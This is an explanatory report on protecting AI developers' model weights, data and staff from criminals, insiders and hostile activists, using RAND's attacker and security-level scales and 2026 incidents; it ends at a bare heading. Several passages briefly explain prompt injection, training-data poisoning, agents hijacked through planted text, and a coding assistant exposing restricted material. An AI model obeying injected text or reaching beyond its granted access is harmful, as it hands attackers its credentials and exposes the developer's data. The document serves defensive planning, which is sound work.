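# Protecting AI systems from non-state attackers and hostile activists with information-security practice

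## What information security covers and what AI adds to it

Information security is the practice of protecting information and the systems that hold it from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, alteration or destruction. Banks, hospitals and software companies have practised it for decades. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now need it against mostly the same attackers, such as criminals who want money, competitors who want to save development work, and employees with a grudge. They also face hostile activists, who attack AI projects for a cause through intrusion, sabotage or violence. People who only picket the office or write angry articles about the company are not attackers in this sense.

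These companies mainly have to protect a model, a program that gets its behaviour from training on large amounts of data, not from rules a programmer wrote. The numbers it learns in training are called its weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer.

### Three aims

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) completes the definition by saying that the purpose of this protection is to provide confidentiality, integrity and availability. *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), explains the three terms. Confidentiality means that only authorised people see the information. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys it, and availability means that those who need it can access it reliably and on time.

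An AI developer loses confidentiality when somebody copies its model weights. RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

An attacker can compromise a model's integrity without breaking in. Suppose a saboteur publishes several hundred doctored web pages, a developer's software collects them along with the rest of the web, and the model trained on them gives bad answers on the one subject the saboteur cares about.

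Availability fails when customers cannot reach the model, perhaps because an attacker has locked the servers that run it. Criminals have long done this to other businesses with ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files until the victim pays, and servers that run a model are in principle no harder to lock. One ransomware program, SamSam, had reportedly earned its makers $5.9 million by 2018, according to RAND.

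The aims also conflict. A model's weights would be safest on a disconnected computer in a vault, but customers expect answers over the internet at any hour. The developer therefore has to keep the weights, its most valuable file, accessible to machines that strangers can contact.

### The working ideas

A control is any technical or organisational measure that lowers the chance of an attack or the harm it does. Door locks and background checks are controls. Backups are too, because they limit the damage even though they don't keep attackers out.

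The attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker could try to get in, a definition close to the one in *Explore Terms*, the glossary of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The surface is often larger than its owner thinks. The breach of LastPass, a password-storage company, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who argues that when an attacker keeps trying, the exposed surface is itself the weakness and the particular bug that lets the attacker in is "just a detail".

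The LastPass flaw was old, and an update would have fixed it. A zero-day is a flaw that the people who could fix it don't yet know about (they have had zero days to work on it), so no update exists and the defender has to rely on other controls. Criminals can succeed without zero-days. Between 2015 and 2018, SamSam's makers attacked machines through flaws that researchers had identified from 2010 to 2012.

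Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. An accountant doesn't need to read the model's weights, and if the accountant's login can't open them, a thief who steals that login can't use it to open them either.

Defence in depth means several independent layers of control, so that one failure does not let the attacker through. If two layers each stop nine attackers in ten and fail independently, one attacker in a hundred passes both. But if the same administrator's password switches off both layers, a thief with that password faces neither. Layers also protect only the route they are on, so an attacker can avoid a well-guarded copy of the weights by stealing a badly guarded spare.

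A red team is a group hired to attack a system and find its weaknesses. Defenders need one because it can find ways in that they have not thought of.

### What is different about an AI system

Much of an AI company is an ordinary software company, with laptops, email and rented servers, and everything above applies to that part unchanged. The first difference is that an AI company also has model weights to protect.

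An AI developer's main asset is essentially one file, which holds the model's weights. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, yet a model's weights fit on a few disks. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computers to run it on. RAND put the running cost in 2024 at under half a cent for roughly 750 words. Safeguards on the developer's servers, such as watching for abuse and closing accounts, don't apply to a stolen copy. The developer also can't cancel the copy the way a bank cancels a stolen card. Stolen medical records can't be recalled either, but a stolen model also gives the thief a working product.

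Keeping a model's weights in one file also helps the defender. A leading model's weights run to terabytes, so an attacker needs time to move them, and a watchful defender may notice. The developer can also keep them on a small number of guarded machines. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the weights with a company's know-how, the methods and design ideas behind its models, which sits in code, chat messages and people's heads and can leak in a conversation. But stolen know-how is worth little to thieves who lack the computers, data and engineers to use it, unless they find a buyer. Most criminals and activists lack all three, so the finished weights are a more valuable target for them.

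A language model also takes instructions from the text it reads. An ordinary email program displays a message without following any instructions in it, because its programmers decided in advance what counts as a command. A language model receives both the user's request and the document it concerns as text, and may act on a line in the document as if the user had written it. An attack that exploits this is called prompt injection. Testing cannot rule it out, since nobody can try every possible text. NIST (2026) has announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, in support of securing AI systems by continuous monitoring and updating.

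AI also adds a risk from training data. Developers scrape much of this data from public websites or buy it from brokers, and some of the strangers who wrote it may have meant harm. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) explains that faults a model picks up this way are hard to remove. A software maker can usually fix an ordinary flaw by correcting the faulty lines and sending out an update. A flaw that a model has learned may require retraining, which is expensive and can make the model worse at its intended tasks, and sometimes no repair is feasible. Musser and colleagues therefore expected companies to keep running systems with known flaws and to limit the damage those flaws could cause. It can also be unclear what counts as a flaw. In their example, a person whose sunglasses confuse a face-recognition system might be attacking it or might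 just be wearing sunglasses.

The newest difference is that companies now run models as agents, which carry out tasks on their own and hold the passwords and access rights to do so. NIST's *least privilege* entry already applies to agents, because it covers processes that act on a user's behalf as well as the users themselves. But the rule is harder to apply to an agent. Unlike a payroll program, which uses its access in the same way every month, an agent uses its access in ways that depend partly on what it has just read. An attacker who plants text where the agent will find it may be able to use the agent's credentials without stealing them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that even without an attacker, an internal coding assistant with broad access may show restricted material to staff who have no clearance for it.

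*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than twenty industry leaders, officials and experts ranked permission frameworks for agents third among the things AI security most needs. The paper discloses that one author co-founded a company that develops oversight tools for agents, though the ranking came from the experts.

### The proposal to extend the old discipline

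The idea of using information security to address these problems, rather than creating a new field, is older than the models now in use. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), urged AI researchers to borrow practices from computer security, such as using red teams and reporting flaws confidentially before publishing them. A 2022 essay on information security and long-term AI risk applied the argument to developers of the most advanced models, since theft of those models could put a dangerous system in careless hands. In the essay's view, a developer could keep out ordinary criminals with effort, but states would be extremely hard to stop.

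A year later, Musser and colleagues recommended that AI organisations and security practitioners experiment with extending existing cybersecurity processes to cover flaws in AI. They were reporting on a workshop held in July 2022 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a Stanford programme. Most known attacks on models still took place in laboratories then, and participants were wary of sweeping changes to law or regulation.

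Standards bodies are now extending information security to cover AI. NIST has long published a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and a current project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, adapts it to AI, with separate versions planned for single agents, groups of agents and developers. (The name follows an executive order of September 2026, which told US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft, classifies and names the attacks on machine learning so that people in the field can use the same terms.

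Gekker and colleagues hold that established cybersecurity practice alone cannot fully deal with the threats to leading AI systems. Yet much of what they recommend is familiar, such as sharing incident reports, auditing companies and writing specifications for red teams, so they seem to be extending that practice more than replacing it.

### RAND's two scales

How much security a developer needs depends on who is attacking. In 2024, RAND published two matching scales, one for attacks and one for defences. Operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) grades an attack by the people, time, money and head start behind it. Security level (SL1 to SL5) grades a system by the attacks it would probably withstand. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the attacker definitions unchanged in 2026.

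| Attack | Upper limit of resources for one operation | Who this includes | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, several days, $1,000, no head start | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random | SL1: likely to stop amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000, own hacking infrastructure | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs | SL2: likely to stop most opportunistic professionals |
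| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million, major infrastructure; or an insider with far less of all this but significant access | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | SL3: likely to stop crime syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, $10 million, state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: likely to stop most of their standard operations |
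| OC5 | 1,000 people years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, infrastructure built over decades | The few operations that the most capable states put first | SL5: might plausibly stop most of these |

The OC scale grades operations rather than organisations, so a crude attack that a highly capable gang sends to thousands of companies counts only as OC1 or OC2. Insiders are in OC3 because a robust defence against them costs about as much as one against a crime syndicate, although the measures only partly overlap. Each security level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

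RAND based the scales on expert judgement, not measured break-in rates. Its researchers interviewed 32 specialists, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and collected scores from 1 to 5 for how feasible each would be for each class of attacker against an average technology company. They then assigned each control to the lowest level whose attackers could carry out the attack it counters. Each score describes a single operation, so it understates the risk to a company that many groups attack.

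The scales also cover only the theft of weights, so a developer could reach SL3 and still train on poisoned data. The headcounts date from 2024. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that by April 2026, AI had made hacking abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. One person with $1,000 can probably do more today than the OC1 row implies.

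### Why states are a separate problem

Non-state attackers fall only roughly into OC1 to OC3, because a government can run a cheap operation and a rich gang can spend more than $1 million. Even so, planning for these three classes is a different task from planning for OC4 and OC5.

A defender concerned only with weaker attackers has fewer attacks to consider. RAND's experts judged eight of the 38 routes to the weights likely infeasible for anyone up to OC3 and feasible only for the classes above. The experts also agreed far more about the weaker attackers. Their views largely converged on SL1 and SL2, and they argued over the details of SL3. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop even the strongest attackers, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

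Raising the cost of an attack also deters some attackers more than others. A criminal group has to find or buy the means for an attack, and it may choose another target if the attack would cost more than it could gain. Activists do not seek profit, so this comparison matters less to them, but they still run out of money and skilled people. A state has usually paid for its tools already and uses them on many targets, so one more attack costs it little. RAND warns against using the cost of breaking into a system to judge how safe it is from states.

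SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. From SL4 upward, the developer can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, and may have to change how its data centres are set up. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach and thought a company would probably need help from the national security community to achieve it. Gekker and colleagues likewise hold that the threat from states exceeds what any single company can handle alone. A company can work towards protection against criminals and activists mostly by itself.

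The goal may still be demanding, because SL2 does not cover insiders at all. RAND names insiders among the biggest risks to a system at that level, and a developer faces that risk from its own employees even if none of its enemies is more skilled than a lone professional hacker.

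## Deciding which non-state attackers to plan for

A developer needs to decide which attackers it wants to stop before it can choose sensible defences. The usual tool is a threat profile, a short written description of one kind of attacker. Without one, a security team tends to prepare for the break-in most recently in the news.

Whoever writes the profile can start from existing lists of attackers. *Attacker Lists* (Shostack, 2014) sets out four. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sorts attackers into criminal groups, state-sponsored groups, hacktivists (hackers with a political cause), insiders and automated attackers. The planner can class an automated attack under whoever launched it, because the operator's motive is the one that matters. An AI developer that leaves out states and adds competitors then has five kinds of attacker to plan for: opportunist hackers, crime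 syndicates, competitors, aggrieved insiders and hostile activists.

### What goes into a profile

For each attacker, the planner records five things: the attacker's aim, resources, likely access, tolerance of being caught, and what the attacker would count as success. Resources are the people, skill, money, time and equipment behind the attempt. Likely access is where the attacker starts, for example on the public internet, in a customer's account or at a desk in the office. Tolerance of being caught is how much risk of arrest, dismissal or a lawsuit the attacker will accept. The attacker's success can differ from the harm done. If a gang steals a model's weights but never gets its ransom, the gang has failed, but the developer has still lost control of the model.

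Some of these entries are standard. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, builds attacker profiles from intent, scope, timeframe and capabilities in *Motivating Organizational Cyber Strategies*. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, divides resources more finely, into technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each is graded in four or five steps. Money runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. Zhang had in mind people who might misuse an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download and run), but the headings also work for people who attack a developer.

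Numbers help define an attacker because labels like "well-resourced" are vague. Two managers can agree to defend against a "well-resourced" group while one imagines a budget of $50,000 and the other $5 million. Zhang read the safety policies of twelve leading AI developers and found that some used such labels without explaining them, while others described no attacker at all.

Zhang's grid deliberately leaves out who the attacker is, so it can't show what attackers want, how willing they are to risk being caught, or what they would count as success. The planner has to judge these from how such attackers have behaved before. The entries below are judgements about typical cases, and the budgets follow RAND's classes.

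| Attacker | Aim | Resources | Likely access | Tolerance of being caught | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist hacker | Quick money, reputation, curiosity | One person, days or weeks, up to $10,000 | Anything exposed to the internet; leaked passwords | Low; moves on when the attempt gets hard | Anything that sells or impresses |
| Crime syndicate | Money | Up to ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Deceptive emails, stolen logins, outdated software, a bribed employee | Moderate; members may live beyond the reach of the victim's police | A ransom or a sale |
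| Competitor | Lower development costs, knowledge of methods | Similar to a syndicate's, plus engineers and computers to use what it takes | A customer account, a contractor, a recruited employee | Very low; a lawsuit could cost more than the theft gained | Usable weights or methods, and no proof of theft |
| Aggrieved insider | Revenge, money or principle | Little money, but a valid login and knowledge of the systems | Already inside | Varies; may rise once the person has decided to leave | Harm the employer notices, or a copy to keep or sell |
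| Hostile activist | To stop AI, or a company's part in something else | From one person with almost no money to a group of hundreds | The street, the lobby, the public website; sometimes a sympathiser on the staff | High for some, who expect arrest | Disruption, exposure, fear or publicity |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes double extortion, in which a criminal syndicate encrypts a victim's files and also steals them, so that it can threaten to publish them. Backups would let an AI developer restore its servers, but they wouldn't stop the syndicate from publishing the model's weights.

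Competitors, unlike most thieves, can use stolen know-how themselves. They also have the most to lose from getting caught, since they have an address and assets that a court can reach.

*AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with secret tampering with models, lists insiders with ideological motives, insiders with personal grievances, and insiders recruited by foreign intelligence services. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds insiders' mistakes. In those cases there is no attacker to profile, but some of the same controls will limit the damage.

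### Activist attacks in 2026

Planners can draw on decades of experience with criminals and disgruntled employees. They have much less evidence about activists who attack AI companies, and most of it dates from 2026.

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April, an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, setting an exterior gate on fire. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, travelled from Texas to kill Altman, then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck its glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. According to the complaint, police found him with kerosene and a document that called for killing AI executives and listed names and addresses for several of them and their investors. Court documents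 quoted in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) show that he wrote of "our impending extinction".

In May he pleaded not guilty to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, and he also faces federal charges. His lawyer attributed his actions to a mental health crisis, and the judge granted her request for an evaluation, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). *You can't trust violence*, an essay by a campaigner against AI risk, called the attack the first violent incident in the name of AI safety that its author knew of. If the allegations are true, one person with very little money threatened a home and an office on the same morning, and other companies' executives were on the list.

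Online threats against AI chiefs and data centres also increased over the same months. They rose sevenfold between late February and May, then fell somewhat in June, according to a count by Liferaft reported in the Wall Street Journal. Liferaft sells social media and dark web monitoring to large companies, and its count covers threats, not attacks. Still, police in San Francisco have responded to several threats against employees of the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of these were unrelated to activism. In June, according to police records, a man who wanted a refund threatened to bring a pistol to Anthropic's office. Front-desk staff need the same protection from an angry customer as from an activist.

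Late on 15 September, police in Montreal found smashed windows and graffiti at a building of Mila, Quebec's AI institute. They believed about ten people were involved and arrested a 25-year-old woman nearby, according to Global News' *10 people suspected of vandalism at AI institute in Montreal*. Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab, Leave Graffiti*, adds that police later released her without conditions, that an unnamed AI company's building nearby was also hit, and that one slogan read "burn the data centers". Despite the word "Ransack" in the headline, police did not mention anyone going inside or taking anything. Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, is prominent for warning about the dangers of AI, so a reputation for caution seems to offer little protection.

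The largest action took place in Amsterdam on 6 November. Protesters broke into the construction site of a Microsoft data centre, climbed a crane and set off flares, and police detained between 150 and 200 people on suspicion of trespassing, according to NDTV's *Protesters Climb Crane, Set Off Flares At Microsoft Data Centre Site* (2026). Police found items on some detainees that may have come from the site and suspected others of damaging property, the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ reported in *У Європі почалися протести проти дата-центрів* (2026). Activists had targeted the site before, and a social media post reproduced by NDTV named the climate group Extinction Rebellion among them.

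AI was only part of the protesters' motive. Walker (2026), in *Protesters Break Into Microsoft Data Center Site To Campaign Against AI*, found their messages split between opposition to data centres and opposition to Israel's attacks on Palestinians. A developer that rents space in someone else's data centre can therefore become a target for people who oppose the landlord or another tenant.

A feature carried by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva mentions other cases, including gunshots fired into an Indianapolis politician's home in April in protest at data-centre plans, and attacks on infrastructure in France and Germany for which far-left or anarchist groups claimed responsibility. It also quotes Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence at Leiden University and thinks more anti-AI violence is quite likely. There have been few attacks so far, and the danger has been to people and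 buildings. Nobody reported any hacking or any attempt on model weights in the Altman, Montreal or Amsterdam cases.

### What sets activists apart

A gang that shuts down a company's servers wants payment for restarting them, but an activist's goal may be the shutdown itself. Nathan Timmer of Geef Tegengas ("push back"), the Dutch group behind the Amsterdam break-in, told a broadcaster, "We don't want it to be built." An attacker with that aim can't be paid to stop, so a ransom negotiator would not help.

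Attackers may also want to expose what a company is doing. Journalists reported, partly from leaked company documents, that Israeli military intelligence stored surveillance data at another of Microsoft's Dutch data centres. Days later, in August 2025, Geef Tegengas protested there. *Protesters Target Dutch Microsoft Data Center for 'Genocidal Collaboration' With IDF* (Common Dreams, 2025) describes activists on a roof and others locked to poles at the entrance. Nothing suggests that the activists obtained the documents, but the case shows that internal documents can be useful to activists even when criminals could not sell them.

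Frightening people takes little effort and works even if nobody carries out the threat. Fear already seems to affect how some people in the AI industry behave. The Wall Street Journal found that some technology leaders now keep quiet about AI to avoid attention, that more of them travel with bodyguards, and that AI companies increasingly advise staff not to wear the company logo.

Activists may also have sympathisers inside the organisations they target. Geef Tegengas urged the data centre's employees in 2025 to stop work. Pull The Plug, a campaign of about 300 people that disrupts industry events in London, has an anonymous funder who works in AI, according to its organisers. When Pinterest laid off a designer while adopting AI, she posted a call to "resist" in the staff chat, and hundreds of colleagues reacted with heart or raised-fist emojis. None of these people attacked anyone, and most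 sympathisers never will, but a group looking for a way in needs only one insider willing to help.

Some activists accept arrest. Wynd Kaufmyn, who went to jail in August 2026 for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters, was apparently the first anti-AI protester jailed for direct action. The risk of being identified on camera does little to deter someone who plans to give their name to reporters. Locks, barriers and guards still work because they don't depend on fear of prosecution.

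### Protest is not attack

An activist belongs in the profile because of conduct. Opinions don't count, and neither does membership of a group that wants AI development stopped.

PauseAI, a confederation of campaign groups in 17 countries, wants that and rejects violence. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and all intimidation and harassment. It said the suspect had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reported that both PauseAI and a separate group, Stop AI, said he had never been a member. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) called the attack indefensible. PauseAI's American branch requires volunteers to sign a commitment to nonviolence and to obeying the law, according to its statement in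 *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*.

A developer that treats peaceful critics, such as groups handing out leaflets, as attackers wastes its guards' time. It may also discourage employees who share the critics' worries from speaking up, and those employees might be the first to notice a colleague planning something harmful.

A group's rules don't bind everyone connected with it, though. Stop AI had an explicit policy of nonviolence from the start, according to *You can't trust violence*. Yet OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a person associated with Stop AI allegedly threatened violence against OpenAI employees. The sensible response is to watch for threats and attempted intrusions by anyone, rather than track the group's members.

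Protesters and intruders can turn up at the same site on the same day. Інше ТВ describes this at a data centre site in Amsterdam, where Fossielvrij NL, a climate campaign, wanted to demonstrate beside the site about the energy that data centres use, while Geef Tegengas tried to break through the fence. Only the people who forced their way in belong in an attacker profile. The same test applies to the wider campaign that weekend, which included a march in Dublin and a demonstration outside Poland's parliament, according to Mint's *Microsoft's $1 billion Amsterdam data centre project faces protests*.

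Some unlawful conduct isn't an attack in this sense. Kaufmyn's blockade kept people out of a building but involved no intrusion, sabotage or violence. A developer may call the police about a blockade and should have a second way into the office, but it doesn't need a threat profile for people who only block an entrance.

### Where activists fall on RAND's scale

RAND defines its operational capacity classes without reference to motive, so activists have no fixed class. It advises readers to pick the class that best fits the operation they are worried about and to adjust their defences where the fit is poor. The names attached to the classes are only examples, and the definitions override them.

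Classifying attackers by headcount alone can mislead. More than a hundred people entered the Amsterdam site, as many as in an OC4 operation, but they had neither the professional skills nor the state backing of one. As a threat to model weights, the crowd was probably closer to OC1. The man accused of attacking Altman's home would also rank as OC1 by his resources, although the attack could have killed someone. The scale rates the threat of weight theft, so an attacker in a low class may still be dangerous to people.

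Inside help affects a group's OC level more than money does. Because insiders count as OC3, activists with no money can move from OC1 to OC3 by finding one employee who will copy a file. In *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?*, Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart point out that many attackers show a mixture of levels and that organisations differ in how they deal with this. Averaging the levels for activists would hide the worst case, so it is safer to write two entries, one for activists with inside help and one for those without.

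Planners also need to adjust RAND's scores for how feasible each attack is, because the scores reflect both whether an attacker could carry out the attack and whether they would be willing to, given the cost and risk. An activist who accepts arrest may try things that a hobbyist with the same budget would refuse, such as walking into a building to reach a machine. RAND's experts disagreed widely about physical entry and recruiting staff, the routes activists are most likely to use, so planners have the least guidance on these.

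### Criminals who work for states

Some criminal gangs work for governments. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Cybercrime* (2025) has a section on cybercrime that directly supports state activity. A gang doing this work is not strictly a non-state attacker, but the victim rarely knows during an attack who ordered it, and a control that stops a ten-person gang will stop it whoever hired the gang.

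Whether a plan for non-state attackers should cover a state-sponsored gang depends on what the state adds. If the state offers a fee or protection from arrest, and the gang brings its usual people and tools, the operation stays within OC3 and the developer should plan for it. If the state supplies zero-days, its own specialists or a year of preparation, the operation becomes OC4, and a plan for non-state attackers won't cover it. A paid gang may also persist where an independent gang would give up, because it doesn't need the theft itself to be profitable.

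A few non-state groups have resources on a state's scale. One way to handle them is to exclude them from a security standard, as Anthropic did in its 2025 security policy. Anthropic described the test for its ASL-3 Security Standard as whether the company was highly protected against non-state attackers trying to steal model weights. The standard covered political hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, as well as state programmes that used broad, untargeted methods. It excluded states that targeted the company specifically and roughly ten non-state groups that had state-level resources or backing and could build new attacks from zero-days.

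In May 2025, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers it planned for, whether or not they worked for a state. Other developers should hesitate before copying this exclusion, because a skilled engineer with a grudge is a non-state attacker who doesn't need a government's help.

A planner can reasonably leave out a very powerful group if the company couldn't afford to stop it and the group has no particular reason to target this company. If the group does have a reason, leaving it out is wishful thinking, and the company should ask its government for help or hold less that is worth stealing. The planner should record any exclusion, the reason for it and the name of the manager who accepted the risk, so that others can later tell a deliberate exclusion from an oversight.

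### A worked example

The example developer is an invented company with a threat profile that fits on a page. It has 300 staff and one model, whose weights take up 1 terabyte, and serves that model from two rented data centres. It would lose $1 billion if somebody stole the weights.

| Attacker | Plan for it? | Class to assume | Most likely target | What to assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist hacker | Yes | OC2 | Website, staff laptops, forgotten test servers | Tries often; leaves when blocked |
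| Crime syndicate | Yes | OC3 | The weights and the servers that run the model | Steals files before encrypting them |
| Competitor | Yes | OC3 | Weights and training methods | Avoids anything traceable; may pose as a customer |
| Aggrieved insider | Yes | OC3 | Whatever the person's job can reach | May be a contractor or work for a data-centre landlord |
| Activist without inside help | Yes | OC1 or OC2 | Executives' homes, the office, data-centre buildings, the website | Accepts arrest; may really be after a landlord or another tenant |
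| Activist with inside help | Yes | OC3 | Internal messages, the weights, the running service | One willing employee is enough |
| Gang working for a state | Yes, if it uses only a gang's resources | OC3 | The weights | Persists even when theft doesn't pay |
| State operation, or non-state group with a state's resources | No | OC4 or OC5 | The weights | The board accepts this risk in writing |

The syndicate is included because stealing the weights could be profitable. An OC3 operation costs at most $1 million, a thousandth of what the developer would lose, so a syndicate that found a buyer could sell the weights for a tiny fraction of their value to the developer and still earn more than it spent.

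Activists with inside help get their own row because all 300 employees have access, so even a small risk per person adds up. Suppose, for illustration, that each employee has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping such a group in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is then 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. Nobody knows the true rate for any company, and at a tenth of the assumed rate the chance would be about 3%.

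The developer should review the page every year, and sooner if an event changes who has a reason to attack, such as layoffs, a new military customer, a threat against an executive or a protest at either data centre. Attackers' technical skill is also growing, which could move a row up a class even if motives stay the same.

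## Listing what to protect and choosing a security level

Once a developer knows which attackers it is planning for, it needs an asset inventory, which is a list of what they could target. The inventory records where each asset is, who can access it, and whether theft, alteration or disruption would do the most harm. Which controls are worth buying depends on that main harm. For example, encryption stops a thief from reading a stolen disk but doesn't help if someone cuts the building's power.

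### The inventory

Theft is the main harm to guard against for model weights, because a developer that notices somebody has altered its weights can restore a clean copy but can't get a stolen copy back. The inventory should list every copy, since a developer that lists only the one serving the public may miss several others. RAND considered five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the company's own use, the public service, and the premises of customers who run the model themselves.

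Training data mostly needs protection from tampering rather than theft. Much of it is public, so a thief gains little by stealing it, but a saboteur who alters it can damage every model trained on it. Private or licensed data also needs protection from theft, because its owners may sue if it leaks.

Source code can be stolen or altered. A competitor would like to read it, but alteration is probably worse, because the programs that train and serve the model handle the weights directly. Research know-how is hard to alter or disrupt, so theft is the harm to plan for. Theft is also the main concern for customer data, which includes whatever customers have typed into the model. A gang that steals this data can threaten to publish it, even without access to the weights.

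Credentials, such as passwords and the digital keys that programs use to identify themselves, are as valuable as the systems they give access to. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that something was wrong on platforms used by its data-labelling vendors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key and had used models outside their assigned work. This access was available for several weeks, and for about two of them it could reach Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any model weights. An inventory should therefore cover keys that vendors' staff could obtain, as well as those the developer deliberately issued.

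Data centres mainly face disruption, although anyone with physical access to the machines may also be able to reach the weights. Staff don't fit the three headings well, because an attacker may threaten or injure them, or bribe or deceive them to reach something else on the list.

### How RAND built its levels

The next decision is how strongly to protect each asset. RAND's security levels are a convenient scale for this, but they rest on expert judgement, so it helps to know who the experts were and how RAND used their answers.

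RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, including eight in information security. Six were government specialists in national security, six were prominent in the security industry, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at leading developers. Only two specialised in insider threats, although the interviewees broadly agreed that insiders were a major source of risk.

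A method of attack, or attack vector, made RAND's list of 38 if the researchers found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that never became public. The 38 fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing that system altogether
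- attacks specific to AI
- gaining unusual access to data or networks, for example by eavesdropping
- physical entry
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

The feasibility scores run from 1 (low) to 5 (high). An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other attacks had to follow, so a 5 for stealing passwords doesn't mean a password thief will get the weights. The experts commented on draft scores and argued about them in workshops. Most gave feedback on only a minority of the methods, and some offered ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the final scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a true average.

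When RAND assigned controls to levels, it treated any attack that scored above 1 as feasible. For example, if an attack scored 1 for OC1 and OC2, 2 for OC3 and 4 for OC4, the control against it would first appear at SL3, even though OC3 attackers would seldom succeed.

That rule is cautious, and so is RAND's scoring of OC3, a class that contains both gangs and insiders. Each OC3 score describes whichever member of the class is best at that attack, so SL3 is designed to stop an imaginary attacker with a gang's hacking skill and an employee's access. RAND's researchers also adjusted the levels by hand after further talks with the experts, for example to add layers of defence, so nobody could recalculate the levels from the scores alone.

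### What SL3 adds to SL2

| Area | SL2 | What SL3 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | On servers only, never on laptops; the developer tracks copies | Central storage on dedicated machines; staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| Access | Hardware security keys and a log for sensitive actions | Approval by several people; people and software watch for unusual behaviour |
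| Software | Frequent updates; secure development standards | Very frequent updates; a list of all software in use |
| Buildings | Guarded data centres; a log of visitors | Regular sweeps for intruders and hidden devices |
| Staff | Regular security training; strict rules for remote work | An insider-threat programme; a way to report concerns |
| Suppliers | A review of their security | Suppliers about as secure as the developer |
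| Testing | Outside reviews; rewards for people who report flaws | Continuous attack testing; an elite outside red team that sees the design and code and also plays the insider |
| Response | A funded plan and qualified staff always available | Decoys that expose intruders; staff who have faced advanced attackers |
| Structure | The basics, applied everywhere | Two independent layers of security |

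Most of SL2 is what a well-run software company should be doing anyway. RAND's main worry at this level is blind spots, such as a team that never turned on its login protection. SL3 is a bigger change, because the developer has to remove points of entry as well as guard them, and assume that the attacker already has some access or ability the developer did not expect.

SL2 leaves out insiders because it is designed to stop OC2, an attacker who starts with no access to the organisation. Many of its controls check whether a person is authorised, and a disgruntled engineer would pass those checks. SL2 also logs sensitive actions, which may help to identify the engineer afterwards, but the weights may already have been stolen.

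At SL3, fewer people can access the weights, and those who can must use restricted software and get colleagues' approval. These controls also help against outsiders, because a criminal using an engineer's stolen login is hard to distinguish from the engineer. A developer therefore has reason to adopt SL3 even if it trusts all its employees.

### Why know-how is harder to contain

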